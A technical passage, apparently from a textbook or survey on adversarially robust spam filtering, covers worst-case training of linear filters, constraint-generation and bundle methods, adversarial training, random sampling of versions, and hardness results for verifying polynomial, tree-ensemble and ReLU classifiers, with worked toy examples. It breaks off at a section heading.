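Minimising the worst case is therefore the same as training with the penalty c‖w‖. The result also holds for other norms when the movements are measured in one norm and the weights in its dual.

In the proof, the spammer has a budget c for the total distance he can move messages. Moving a message by a distance e raises its loss by at most e‖w‖, so he can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. To reach that limit, he needs a message whose loss rises as soon as he starts moving it. Since the data aren't separable, every filter misclassifies at least one message, and he can use the whole budget on it.

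If the data are separable, the penalised loss can exceed the worst-case loss, so in general it is only an upper bound. For example, suppose a filter has one feature, with w = 1 and b = 0, and scores the only spam message 3 and the only ham message −3. An opponent with c = 1 can lower the spam's score to 2, where its loss is still 0, but the penalty c‖w‖ adds 1 to the penalised loss.

An ordinary SVM penalises ½‖w‖² instead of c‖w‖, but the two are equivalent for a suitable choice of constants. If training with the constant C produces a filter with non-zero weights w, the corresponding budget is c = ‖w‖/C. For example, ‖w‖ = 5 and C = 1 give a budget of 5, which over 4,000 emails averages 0.00125 per message, much less than one word. The SVM offers some protection, but far less than the conservative labelling rule requires.

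The rule gives each spam its own budget, and the penalty moves inside the hinge loss:

Σ over spam of max(0, 1 − (w·xᵢ + b) + r‖w‖).

Xu and colleagues object to separate budgets. To cover every way of sharing a budget c among m messages, separate budgets must let each message move by c, for a total of mc. This can make the penalty m times as large, which they call overly conservative. Their argument is good for random noise, which is unlikely to push every message in the worst direction at once.

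A limit shared across messages is less convincing for spam, because a spammer who disguises one message can disguise the next just as well, and the designer wants the filter to catch both. As the previous section showed, a shared limit makes no difference if the constraints are strict. It matters here only because training minimises a total loss.

The theorem also requires a symmetric set of movements, so it doesn't cover a spammer who can only add words. But it suggests a way to choose the penalty. Xu and colleagues propose splitting the training data in half and treating one half as an altered copy of the other. The size and direction of the differences between the halves then indicate which norm and budget to use. A spam team could do something similar with old campaigns and their later rewordings.

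Researchers have tried to extend the connection beyond linear filters with a yes-or-no output. *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) studies ellipsoids and polyhedra for classifiers that predict a whole structure instead of a single label. Xu and colleagues extended the connection to kernel SVMs, where the opponent moves messages in the space that the kernel creates. They also related those movements to changes in the original features, but *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to that part of their work. The result for linear filters doesn't depend on that part.

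## Training by repeatedly finding the worst message

The formulas in the previous section replace infinitely many constraints with a few extra variables, but the resulting programs can be very large, and some regions have no such formula. A designer can instead train on a short list of spam versions and extend the list whenever the filter fails on a version that isn't on it. This method, constraint generation, has four steps:

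1. Train the filter on the ham and on the listed spam versions. At first, the list contains only the original spam messages.
2. For each spam, search the reachable region for the version with the lowest score under the current filter.
3. If that version misses its required score by more than a tolerance ε, add it to the list.
4. If the list has grown, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

*Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) describes this loop for convex problems in general. Each added constraint rules out the current filter but keeps every filter that satisfies the full set of constraints.

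### Two rounds on the toy example

Take the spam (1, 2, 0), to which the spammer can add up to three "meeting"s, and the hams (0, 1, 3) and (2, 0, 3). In the first round, the list contains only (1, 2, 0). The filter with the smallest ‖w‖ that scores this spam at least 1 and both hams at most −1 is

w = (1/9, 2/9, −5/9), b = 4/9.

"Meeting" gets the largest weight because both hams contain it three times and the original spam doesn't. The version (1, 2, t) scores 1 − 5t/9, so the worst one is t = 3, which scores −2/3. It would get through, and it falls 5/3 short of the required score, so it goes on the list.

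In the second round, the spam has to score at least 1 at both t = 0 and t = 3. The best filter is now

w = (2/3, 4/3, 0), b = −7/3.

Every version of the spam scores exactly 1 and both hams score −1, so the search finds no violation and the loop stops with two constraints instead of infinitely many. This protection reduces the margin between spam and ham, which is 2/‖w‖, from about 3.3 to 1.3.

### What the designer knows when the loop stops

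If the search always finds the lowest score, every reachable version of every training spam scores at least 1 − ε when the loop stops. These scores are at least 0 as long as ε is at most 1, so the filter satisfies the conservative labelling rule exactly, and the tolerance only reduces the margin.

The designer can also work out how far the weights are from optimal. The list omits some constraints, so ½‖w‖² can't be larger than the optimum of the full problem. She can get an upper bound by adding ε/2 to b and then dividing w and b by 1 − ε/2, which gives a filter that satisfies every constraint. The true optimum therefore lies between ½‖w‖² and ½‖w‖²/(1 − ε/2)². These bounds differ by about 11% when ε = 0.1 and about 1% when ε = 0.01. Mutapcic and Boyd derive similar bounds for any convex problem with a known solution that satisfies all the constraints with room to spare.

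With slack variables, a version goes on the list only if its loss exceeds the message's current slack ξᵢ by more than ε. When the loop stops, the worst-case loss of spam i is at most ξᵢ + ε. If this bound is at most 1, the spammer can't disguise that message.

### How many rounds it takes

Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the loop stops. Suppose a filter violates a constraint by more than ε. All later filters must satisfy that constraint, so if a unit change in the unknowns changes a score by at most G, each later filter is more than ε/G away from the first. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a ball of radius R. For n unknowns, the number of rounds is at most

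(2RG/ε + 1)ⁿ.

The published formula has RG instead of 2RG because the proof uses a ball's diameter as its radius. In the toy example, R = 5 and G = 4 are large enough, so with ε = 0.01 the bound is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ rounds, though the loop took two.

Mutapcic and Boyd also found that the loop needs far fewer rounds in practice. When they designed an array of 40 antennas whose positions were uncertain, the loop had a very good design after 10 rounds and reached a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20. In another test, starting each round from the previous solution reduced the solver's steps over 20 rounds from 622 to 124.

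The proof works only if scores change gradually. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, use the same loop to tell a rejected loan applicant which changes would lead to approval, even if the applicant carries them out imprecisely. They give an example in which the loop never stops because the classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1, which scores all failures the same. The solution has to move by 1/2 to be safe, but the search may return failures that move it by only 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/64, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1/3. A filter designer should therefore search for the version of a message with the lowest score, not just any version that passes.

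### The method of Teo and colleagues

Teo and colleagues built a training method for altered inputs around this loop. Their loss for an input x with the correct label y is

sup over y′ and s of Γ(y, y′)·(f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)) + Δ(y, y′, s).

Here s is an alteration, f(x, y) is the classifier's score for label y, Δ is the penalty for answering y′ when the input has undergone alteration s, and Γ ≥ 0 weights the difference in scores. The loss is at least the largest penalty an alteration can cause. For a spam filter, let f(x, y) = ½y(w·x + b) and Γ = 1, and let Δ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The correct label then contributes 0 and the wrong one contributes 1 − y(w·s(x) + b), so the formula gives the worst-case hinge loss.

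The general form also covers problems with many labels, such as sorting mail into folders. The designer needs only a routine that returns the worst alteration for a given message and classifier, not a formula for the region.

Their main algorithm keeps a separate list for each message and retrains as soon as it finds a violation, instead of searching the other regions first. It stops after a full pass that adds nothing. They tested it on handwritten digits with twenty alterations, such as small shifts and rotations, and compared it with adding all the altered copies to the training data in advance. Both methods made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM. The algorithm's classifier depended on about half as many training examples as the one trained on all the copies.

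Teo and colleagues use an earlier result to bound the number of steps at order 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance. They state that this can be improved to 1/ε but omit the details. Making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10. Both bounds have a fixed exponent, whereas the exponent in Mutapcic and Boyd's bound grows with the number of words.

### Finding the worst version by sorting

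In their scaling region, Teo and colleagues let the spammer multiply up to K word counts by factors between l and u, and they find the worst version of the message by sorting. Word j contributes cⱼ = wⱼxⱼ to the score. If cⱼ is positive, the spammer's best choice is to multiply the count by l, which lowers the score by (1 − l)cⱼ. If cⱼ is negative, his best choice is to multiply it by u, which lowers the score by (u − 1)|cⱼ|. Factors in between never do better because the score is linear.

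The search sorts the contributions and compares the two ends of the list. It takes whichever end gives the larger drop, removes that word and repeats this K times. On the tuning emails, the best settings were K = 10, l = 0.5 and u = 8. Suppose l and u stay the same, K is 3, and the contributions are −1, −0.5, 1, 4 and 6.

| Step | Drop from the lowest contribution | Drop from the highest contribution | Choice |
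|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 (from −1) | 3 (from 6) | multiply the first count by 8 |
| 2 | 3.5 (from −0.5) | 3 (from 6) | multiply the second count by 8 |
| 3 | none (1 is positive) | 3 (from 6) | halve the last count |

The score falls by 13.5 in total. Sorting takes most of the time, so the search takes time proportional to d log d for d words.

The search takes the message's label as an input and looks for the lowest score if the message is spam and the highest if it is ham. To apply the conservative labelling rule, under which only spam moves, a designer needs to run the search on spam alone.

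### Lower and upper bounds from the bundle method

If the loop adds one constraint per message in each round, 4,000 messages and 100 rounds can produce 400,000 constraints. A bundle method adds only one per round for the whole training set. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis applied such a method to word deletion, as an alternative to the large quadratic program, in their chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues.

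Training minimises J(w) = ½‖w‖² + C·L(w), where L(w) is the total worst-case loss. In each round, the program finds the worst version of every message under the current filter and holds these versions fixed. This gives a linear function of w that equals L at the current filter and, because L is convex, never exceeds it elsewhere. The maximum of 0 and the linear functions found so far is therefore a lower bound on L. The next filter minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times this bound.

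That minimum is a lower bound on the best possible J, and the value of J at any filter the program has tried is an upper bound. The program stops when the gap between the two is smaller than ε.

For example, suppose C = 2 and the filter has one word and no constant. The only training message is a spam in which the spammer can set the word's count to anything from 1 to 3. At w = 0, every version has a loss of 1. If the search returns the version with a count of 3, the first linear function is 1 − 3w. Minimising ½w² + 2·max(0, 1 − 3w) gives w = 1/3 and a lower bound of about 0.06. At this w, the worst version has a count of 1 and a loss of 2/3, so J is about 1.39, which is the upper bound. Adding the second linear function, 1 − w, moves the minimum to w = 1, where both bounds are 0.5, so the program stops.

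Teo, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2010) prove in *Bundle Methods for Regularized Risk Minimization* that the gap falls below ε within on the order of 1/ε rounds. They say their analysis also gives the faster rate for the type of algorithm that Teo and colleagues had adapted. But the equivalence they describe is for a version with one slack variable for the whole training set, and the earlier algorithm has one per message. In the deletion experiments, the bundle method needed at most a few hundred rounds.

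The objective can go up from one round to the next, so a designer should keep the filter with the lowest J rather than the most recent one. The searches for different messages don't depend on one another, so she can run them on different computers.

### One message at a time

All of these methods solve a full training problem in every round. Teo and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs less computation. It takes one message, finds its worst version, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss on that version. It then moves to the next message without keeping a list.

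They bound how far the average loss over T steps can exceed the best possible one. The excess is at most

R²(1 + log T)/(2λT),

where R limits the size of the loss gradient and λ is the weight on the penalty ½‖w‖². With R = 1 and λ = 0.01, one pass over 4,000 emails gives an excess of at most 0.12, and ten passes give at most 0.015. This result needs a convex loss and a search that finds the true worst version.

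*Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) addresses robust convex problems, where solving the full problem repeatedly can be prohibitively slow. It replaces both the full solution and the exact search with gradient-type steps that take little computation.

### When the search misses the worst version

Suppose the search in the toy example only tries adding one "meeting". In the first round it finds (1, 2, 1), which scores 4/9, and puts it on the list. The next filter has w = (6/29, 12/29, −20/29) and b = 19/29. This filter gives (1, 2, 1) a score of exactly 1, so the search finds no violation and the loop stops. But the version with three "meeting"s scores about −0.38 and gets through the filter.

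An inexact search underestimates the worst-case loss, so the loop can stop too early. The lower bound on the objective is still valid, because every listed constraint is a real one. The upper bound is not, so the filter is no longer guaranteed to block everything in the region. Mutapcic and Boyd recommend running the search with maximum effort before accepting a solution, which makes an early stop less likely but can't rule it out.

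If the region is difficult, the designer may have enough computing time to search it exactly. *An exact approach for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) combines the loop with branch and bound, which divides the region into parts and discards those that can't contain the worst point. For certain neural networks, Maragno and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, where some variables must be whole numbers. Such searches can take a very long time on large problems.

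### Adding the spammer's versions to the training data

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) simplifies the loop so that it works with any training software. The framework, RAD, trains a classifier, runs an attack routine on each spam message, and adds the resulting versions to the training data as new spam, repeating these steps until the routine returns nothing new. RAD usually needed between 5 and 20 rounds and could handle thousands of features. An earlier method by Li and Vorobeychik also generated constraints, but it had to solve a much harder optimisation problem and could handle only 10 to 30 features.

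Li and colleagues claim that RAD minimises an upper bound on the optimal adversarial risk. The adversarial risk A(β) of a classifier with parameters β is its total training loss, including the penalty on the weights, after the attack routine has altered every spam. If T(β) is the training loss on the final, extended data, their proposition is

min A ≤ T(β) for every β.

On its own, this inequality says little about the retrained filter. It shows that some filter has an adversarial risk below the retrained filter's training loss, but not that the retrained filter does. The proof contains a more useful result. When RAD stops, the training data already include every version that the attack routine produces against the final filter β*. The losses of those versions are part of the total, and the other losses can't be negative, so

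A(β*) ≤ T(β*).

The final training loss is therefore an upper bound on the damage this attack routine can do to the training set. For other filters, the inequality can fail because the data may lack the message versions that would get past them. The bound also doesn't cover a spammer who finds a better attack than the routine does.

The ceiling can be much too high. RAD in effect gives every version its own slack variable, so a spam with 15 added versions counts as much as 16 separate spams, which may push the filter towards blocking ham. Li and colleagues report that retraining didn't significantly reduce accuracy on unaltered messages. They warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the designer reweights the added messages to restore the original balance. Counting only the largest loss for each spam would solve the problem and keep the guarantee, but the designer would have to modify the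 training software.

The attack routine changes one randomly chosen feature at a time to benefit the spammer, and repeats the search from several starting points. To allow for failed searches, the bound includes a margin that depends on the probability p_L of missing the best attack. For 1,000 spams and p_L = 1%, the margin is about 19 missed spams at 95% confidence. The calculation treats failures on different messages as independent, which is optimistic for spam because a search that fails on one message will probably also fail on others from the same campaign.

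### Adversarial training of neural networks

Adversarial training applies the same loop to a neural network. For each batch of messages, a program changes the features in the direction that increases the loss, keeps the result within the region, and then updates the network's weights on the altered batch. It usually takes only a few steps per search and discards the altered messages afterwards.

One of the simplest searches applies to a box, where each feature has its own range. The program computes the gradient of the score and moves every feature to whichever end of its range should lower the score. Mutapcic and Boyd list this as an approximate search, but it is exact for a linear filter because the gradient is the same everywhere.

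For a network, it can go wrong even with one feature. Suppose the score after t added "meeting"s is

1 + t − 3·max(0, t − 1),

which a very small network can compute. At t = 0 the score rises with t, so the search leaves the message unchanged and reports a loss of 0. But three added "meeting"s lower the score to −2, where the loss is 3. Starting again from t = 2 would reveal the problem, which is why multiple starting points help. With thousands of features, no practical number of starting points guarantees success.

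The training problem is no longer convex either, so small updates may not lead to the best network. A low loss at the end of adversarial training shows that the network withstands the attacks the program tried, but it doesn't certify the whole region.

### Sampling versions at random

A designer with no search at all can draw versions at random and train only on those. This is the scenario approach, which Mutapcic and Boyd place halfway between probabilistic and worst-case methods. It comes with a guarantee for convex problems. Suppose she draws N constraints independently and finds the best filter that satisfies them all. With n unknowns, the probability that this filter violates more than a fraction ε of all constraints, weighted by how likely she was to draw them, is at most

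Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

The toy filter has four unknowns, so the designer needs about 1,300 draws to be 99.9% sure that at most 1% of random versions violate their constraints. With the 206,908 features in the emails that Teo and colleagues used, she needs about 21 million draws. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the region or on how she draws the versions.

This guarantee is enough if the changes are random, but a spammer chooses his changes. Suppose he can add one word from a dictionary of 23,000, and only one of those words gets his message through. A random addition succeeds once in 23,000 tries, far below the 1% limit, and 1,300 random draws have only about a 5% chance of including the word. The filter can meet the guarantee and still be easy to evade, because a spammer who can send test messages may find the word and then put it in every email.

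Random versions are even less informative in a Euclidean ball. The worst-case search finds the largest possible drop in a linear filter's score in one step. With 206,908 features, a random move of length r typically changes the score by about 1/455 of that drop, and even the most damaging of 21 million such moves would probably achieve little more than 1% of it.

Sampling is more useful for changes that have no mathematical description, such as rewrites by a language model. The designer can generate thousands of rewrites and train on them, but the guarantee then applies only to further rewrites from the same model with the same prompts.

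## Where the line between tractable and intractable worst cases runs

The training loop in the previous section depends on a search that finds the lowest-scoring version of each spam. With a linear filter, a designer can train efficiently against any region she can search efficiently, and under certain conditions the reverse is also true. With a neural network, the search can be hard even if the region is a simple box, and for some filters the training problem is also hard.

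### From search to training and back

The proof that an efficient search is enough uses the ellipsoid method. Each filter is a point whose coordinates are its weights and its constant, and the filters that satisfy every constraint form a convex set. The designer limits the size of the weights to keep this set bounded and starts with an ellipsoid that contains it. She then searches for a spam version z that the filter at the ellipsoid's centre scores below 1. If she finds one, she can rule out at least half of the ellipsoid, because every acceptable filter satisfies w·z + b ≥ 1 and the centre doesn't. She draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and tests its centre.

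With the toy filter's four unknowns, each step reduces the ellipsoid's volume by about 12%. If the acceptable filters fill at least a small ball, the method must find one before the ellipsoid's volume falls below the ball's. The number of steps grows polynomially with the number of unknowns, unlike Mutapcic and Boyd's bound for the ordinary loop.

Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, use this method to train linear filters. They assume the labels are correct and that some linear filter classifies every reachable version of every training message correctly. The method finds such a filter after testing on the order of d²L candidates, where d is the number of features and L is the number of bits needed to write down the data and the solution. The emails that Teo and colleagues used have 206,908 features, so d² alone is about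 4.3 × 10¹⁰. The result shows that the problem is tractable, but a designer would still use the ordinary loop or one of the formulas for linear filters.

Montasser and colleagues also show that the search is efficient if there is a separation oracle for the region. This is an algorithm that takes any vector and either confirms that it lies in the region or returns a flat boundary separating it from the region. For example, if the spammer can add up to three "meeting"s to (1, 2, 0), the oracle can return the boundary "at most three 'meeting's" for the vector (1, 2, 5). The ellipsoid method uses the oracle to search the region for a version that scores too low. As before, gaps in the region don't matter.

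Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved in 1981 that an algorithm that efficiently optimises every linear objective over a convex set can be used to find violated constraints efficiently, and vice versa. Their theorem requires the set to lie inside a ball of known size and to contain a smaller ball, and it allows a small error in each answer.

Montasser and colleagues prove a related converse for filters. Any procedure that efficiently checks whether an arbitrary linear filter classifies a whole region correctly provides an approximate separation oracle for that region. This result is about checking a filter, and a training procedure might conceivably work without that check.

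A training procedure can't avoid solving the worst-case search if it has to work for any ham, including ham with fractional feature values. Take a training set with one spam x and one ham h, and suppose the region R(x) that the spammer can reach from x is closed and bounded. A linear filter can separate h from R(x) if and only if h lies outside the convex hull of R(x). A training procedure that returns such a filter, or reports that none exists, is therefore a separation oracle for the hull. The ellipsoid method can use this oracle to solve the worst-case search, up to a small error.

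A badly chosen region can make training hard even for a linear filter. Suppose the spammer can delete any words but must keep at least one from each pair on a list. He might have to keep either "pills" or "tablets" so that readers know what he is selling. Each such restriction makes the region more realistic, but if the designer can list any pairs she wants, finding the most damaging deletions is the maximum-weight independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

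### What wrong labels change

Users mislabel messages, so a real training set may have no filter that satisfies every constraint. If the labels can be wrong in any pattern, finding the filter that makes the fewest mistakes is intractable even when spammers change nothing, as Montasser and colleagues note from earlier work. The soft version of SVM training is tractable because it instead minimises the worst-case hinge loss, which is convex. But a few badly mislabelled messages can dominate the total loss, so the resulting filter may make many more mistakes than the best one.

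Montasser and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for random classification noise, in which each label is independently wrong with the same probability η < ½. Their attacker can move every message, including ham, within a norm ball of radius γ. If some linear filter withstands this attacker on correctly labelled data, the algorithm finds one whose error rate on the noisy data is at most η + ε under attacks of radius up to γ/2. They say this radius can be raised to cγ for any fixed c < 1.

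The algorithm uses a modified hinge loss. Suppose the training set contains ten copies of a spam and one of them has the label "ham". If the filter gives the message a score of s ≥ 1, the average hinge loss is 0.1(1 + s). It rises with s, so the one wrong label pulls the score down to 1. The modified loss for a spam label is

0.9(1 − s) for s ≤ 1 and 0.1(1 − s) for s > 1,

with the sign of s reversed for a ham label. Correct labels now earn a little credit for scores beyond 1, and the average loss is 0.18 for every s ≥ 1. The wrong label no longer affects the score there. (The actual algorithm makes this credit slightly larger than the noise rate.)

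Mistakes in spam labels are unlikely to be this random. Users probably report a newsletter they forgot they signed up for much more often than a message from a colleague. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) leaves more realistic noise models to future work, including Massart noise, where the probability of a wrong label can vary between messages up to some limit.

### Deleting the same words from every message

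In Globerson and Roweis's deletion model, the spammer chooses which K words to delete from each message separately, and the designer finds the spammer's best choice by sorting. In their chapter with Teo and Smola in the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, they also consider an opponent who must delete the same K words from every message. This opponent is weaker because he has fewer options, but it is harder to train a filter against him.

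Training is still convex in w and b, for the same reason as before. The difficulty is in finding the worst set of deletions. If the opponent chooses deletions separately for each message, finding the worst set only means maximising each message's drop in score, which is a sum of one term per word. If the same deletions apply to every message, it means maximising a sum of many hinge losses, where the damage from deleting one word depends on which other words the opponent deletes.

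For example, let b = 0 and K = 2. One spam scores 3, because "pills" and "cheap" contribute 2 each and "meeting" contributes −1. Another scores 1.5, all of it from "casino". Deleting "pills" or "cheap" alone leaves the first spam at 1, with no loss, while deleting "casino" leaves the second at 0, with a loss of 1. A search that picks the most damaging word first therefore starts with "casino" and ends with a total loss of 1. Deleting "pills" and "cheap" instead lowers the first spam to −1, for a total loss of 2.

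Fractional deletions don't help here, although they turned the problem with separate deletions into a linear program. The total loss is a convex function of the deletions, and an algorithm maximising a convex function can get stuck at a local maximum. The chapter concludes that the problem "does not seem to be efficiently solvable" but gives no proof.

The search is NP-hard. To see why, take any group of people and create one word for each person. For every two people who know each other, create a spam containing only their two words. Let every weight be 1 and b be 0. Each spam then scores 2, and its loss is 1 if the opponent deletes both words and 0 otherwise. The largest total loss is therefore the largest number of acquainted pairs among any K people, which equals K(K − 1)/2 exactly when some K people all know one another. Deciding whether such a group exists is the clique problem, which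 is NP-complete.

This argument doesn't prove that training is hard, because its training set contains only spam. The designer can set every weight to 0 and b to 1, and then no deletion causes any loss.

The strict rule also avoids the difficulty because, as with a shared limit on added words, sharing makes no difference to strict constraints. The designer can therefore use the quadratic program for separate deletions. With slack variables, that program is too pessimistic. In the "casino" example, it gives a total loss of 3 because it lets the opponent delete different words from the two messages. Checking every shared set is feasible only for small K. With 206,908 words and K = 10, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁶ sets.

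### Filters that use pairs of words

For non-linear filters, the known hardness results differ in what the attacker can do and in whether they concern checking or training.

| Filter | What the attacker can do | Checking one message | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | anything within a region that has an efficient separation oracle | efficient | efficient if some filter satisfies every constraint |
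| Degree-2 polynomial | change every feature by up to δ | NP-hard | intractable if NP ≠ RP |
| Sum of decision trees | change every feature freely | NP-hard | not settled by the result |
| ReLU network with one hidden layer | move a little in every direction | coNP-hard | hard even without an attacker |

A degree-2 polynomial filter adds products of two features to its score, so it can treat "free" differently when "pills" is also present. The score is still linear in the filter's coefficients, so the designer can fit the filter to correctly labelled messages with a linear program when there is no spammer. Linearity also keeps the worst-case loss convex when there is a spammer.

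The products make the search hard, because the best change to one feature depends on the changes to others. Suppose the score is 1 + x₁x₂, and both features start at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. (Features can be negative if the designer subtracts their averages.) Changing only one of them has no effect. Moving both by 2 lowers the score to −3 if they move in opposite directions and raises it to 5 if they move in the same direction. With d features, the box of allowed changes has 2ᵈ corners.

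Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) proved in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* that training is hard too. In their setting, the labels are correct, the attacker can change every feature by up to δ, and some degree-2 filter makes no errors under any such change. Even then, if NP ≠ RP, no efficient algorithm can always find a degree-2 filter with a worst-case error rate below 1/4. NP ≠ RP means that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP, and is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

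Awasthi and colleagues explain why a hard search doesn't by itself prove that training is hard. If the training data consist of a single spam message, a filter that classifies everything as spam is correct and impossible to evade. They therefore construct a set of labelled points that forces any correct filter to have almost the same coefficients as a chosen polynomial. The number of points grows with the square of the number of features. Training a filter on these points would determine how large the polynomial can get within a box, which is NP-hard to compute.

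This is consistent with the theorem of Montasser and colleagues. The theorem also covers linear filters on features computed from the message, such as products of word counts, but the designer then needs a separation oracle for the convex hull of the region in the new features. A box of word counts becomes a complicated curved set once the products are included, and if NP ≠ RP, no efficient oracle for its hull exists.

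Awasthi and colleagues also give a partial remedy. They replace each change zᵢ, a number between −δ and δ, with a vector uᵢ of length at most δ, and each product zᵢzⱼ with the dot product uᵢ·uⱼ. The search then becomes a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle. Numbers are a special case of vectors, so this relaxed attacker is at least as strong as the real one. If the relaxed attacker can't change the verdict, neither can the real one.

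If he can, randomly rounding his vectors back to numbers produces a real attack, though its changes may exceed δ by at most a factor of order √(log n) for n features. With 206,908 features, √(log n) is about 3.5, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. Training with this search gives a filter that withstands changes up to δ divided by the same factor.

### Networks and trees

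Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum s of their inputs and output max(0, s). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, consider the question of whether some input to such a network satisfies given linear constraints while its outputs satisfy others. They prove that this is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, the problem about logical clauses, into a network. Each yes/no variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause that is true if at least one of q₁, q₂ and q₃ is true, the network computes

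1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. It then adds up the results. An algorithm that can tell whether the total ever reaches the number of clauses can solve 3-SAT.

The hardness proof requires each input to be 0 or 1, but linear constraints also allow values in between. To exclude them, the published version requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. This fails because x = 0.5 gives 0, which is within that range. Requiring the sum to equal ε fixes the problem, since only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy this. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) later proved hardness for networks with just one layer and simple constraints. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) added a bound that was missing from an earlier argument for NP-completeness.

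A spam filter has one output, and its designer wants to know whether that output stays above a threshold throughout a region. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this is coNP-hard to decide even for a network with one hidden layer, so deciding whether some version of a message in the region evades the filter is NP-hard. The result holds for any threshold and any region that extends at least slightly in every direction, including norm balls and boxes. It doesn't cover a spammer who can change only one word. In that case, the score of a network with one hidden layer is made up of straight segments, and the search only has to check the ends of each segment.

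Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard. They also show that, under a standard assumption, the running time can't be a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a function of the number of features, even for networks with one hidden layer. The power has to grow with the number of features, so having few features helps less than one might hope.

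Decision trees become hard to search when a filter adds up their scores. A single tree gives a fixed score to each of its leaves, and each leaf corresponds to a box of feature vectors, so the search only has to check which boxes overlap the region the spammer can reach. But filters often add the scores of many trees, and *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that finding any input with a positive total is then NP-complete. The proof turns each clause of a 3-SAT problem into a tree. With 13 clauses, for example, each tree gives 1 point if its clause is true and −13 if it is false, so the total is 13 if every clause is true and at most −1 otherwise. Each test in these trees compares one feature with a threshold, as in ordinary tree software, and the attacker can change every feature as much as he likes.

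These results about networks and trees do not show that robust training is hard, since the best filter may be easy to check. But training a network is hard anyway. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof that training ReLU networks is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Many researchers believe that such problems are harder than those in NP. The same paper attributes the difficulty of checking a network to its activation function, because without one the network is linear and easy to check. It explains that questions about the weights, such as training, can be hard even without an activation function, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another.

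These proofs use specially constructed networks and trees, so a typical filter may be easier to check. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues against one reason to expect this, that a little random noise in the weights would destroy the special structure.

### When honest senders can choose as well

Hardt and colleagues' hardness result is about training a filter rather than checking one, and it applies to general costs but not to separable ones. Honest senders can adapt in their model, so a ham message only has to pass in one of its versions, which makes the problem non-convex. For example, if a sender can send either (1, 2, 3) or (1, 1, 3), a filter is acceptable if it passes either vector, but a mixture of two acceptable filters may pass neither.

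The chapter in the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues describes the same difficulty in feature selection, where a helper keeps the K words in each message that minimize the loss. The helper's choice is easy to find for a fixed filter, but the training problem is no longer convex and seems to remain hard. The designer therefore needs both an efficient search and a convex training problem.

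### Bounding a network's score

A designer who wants to use a network can calculate a lower bound on the score instead of the exact lowest score. If this bound is at least 0, the network classifies every version in the region as spam.

Take the small network from the previous section, whose score after t added "meeting"s is 1 + t − 3·max(0, t − 1). As a network with two neurons, it computes

h₁ = max(0, t), h₂ = max(0, t − 1) and score = 1 + h₁ − 3h₂.

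Suppose the spammer can add "meeting" up to twice. The true lowest score is 0, at t = 2, so he can't get through. To confirm this with intervals, the designer works forward through the network. Since t lies between 0 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1 + 0 − 3·1 = −2. This bound is correct but too low to prove that he can't get through, because it combines h₁ = 0, which requires t = 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires t = 2.

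A tighter relaxation accounts for how the neurons depend on t. Between t = 0 and t = 2, h₁ equals t, and h₂ never rises above the line t/2. The score is therefore at least 1 + t − 3t/2 = 1 − t/2, which is at least 0 throughout the range, and this is enough to certify the network. In larger networks, such lines are no longer exact, and their errors add up from layer to layer.

If the spammer can add three words from a dictionary of 23,000, giving each word count its own interval would let him add three copies of every word, or 69,000 words. This can be avoided because each neuron in the first layer starts from a weighted sum of the word counts, just like a linear filter. The designer can work out the exact range of each sum from the formulas for linear filters and use intervals only after that.

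She can also train the network to improve its bounds. This method, called certified training, calculates the loss from the bound instead of the true worst case and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In the example, changing the weight of h₂ from −3 to −1 raises the interval bound from −2 to 0, and the network passes the test. But its score now never falls below 1, however many times "meeting" appears in a message, so it can't use the word as evidence of ham. Awasthi and colleagues note that penalties based on such certificates have made networks more robust in practice, but the methods give no guarantee of how close the certified bound is to the network's true robustness.

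### Exact solvers

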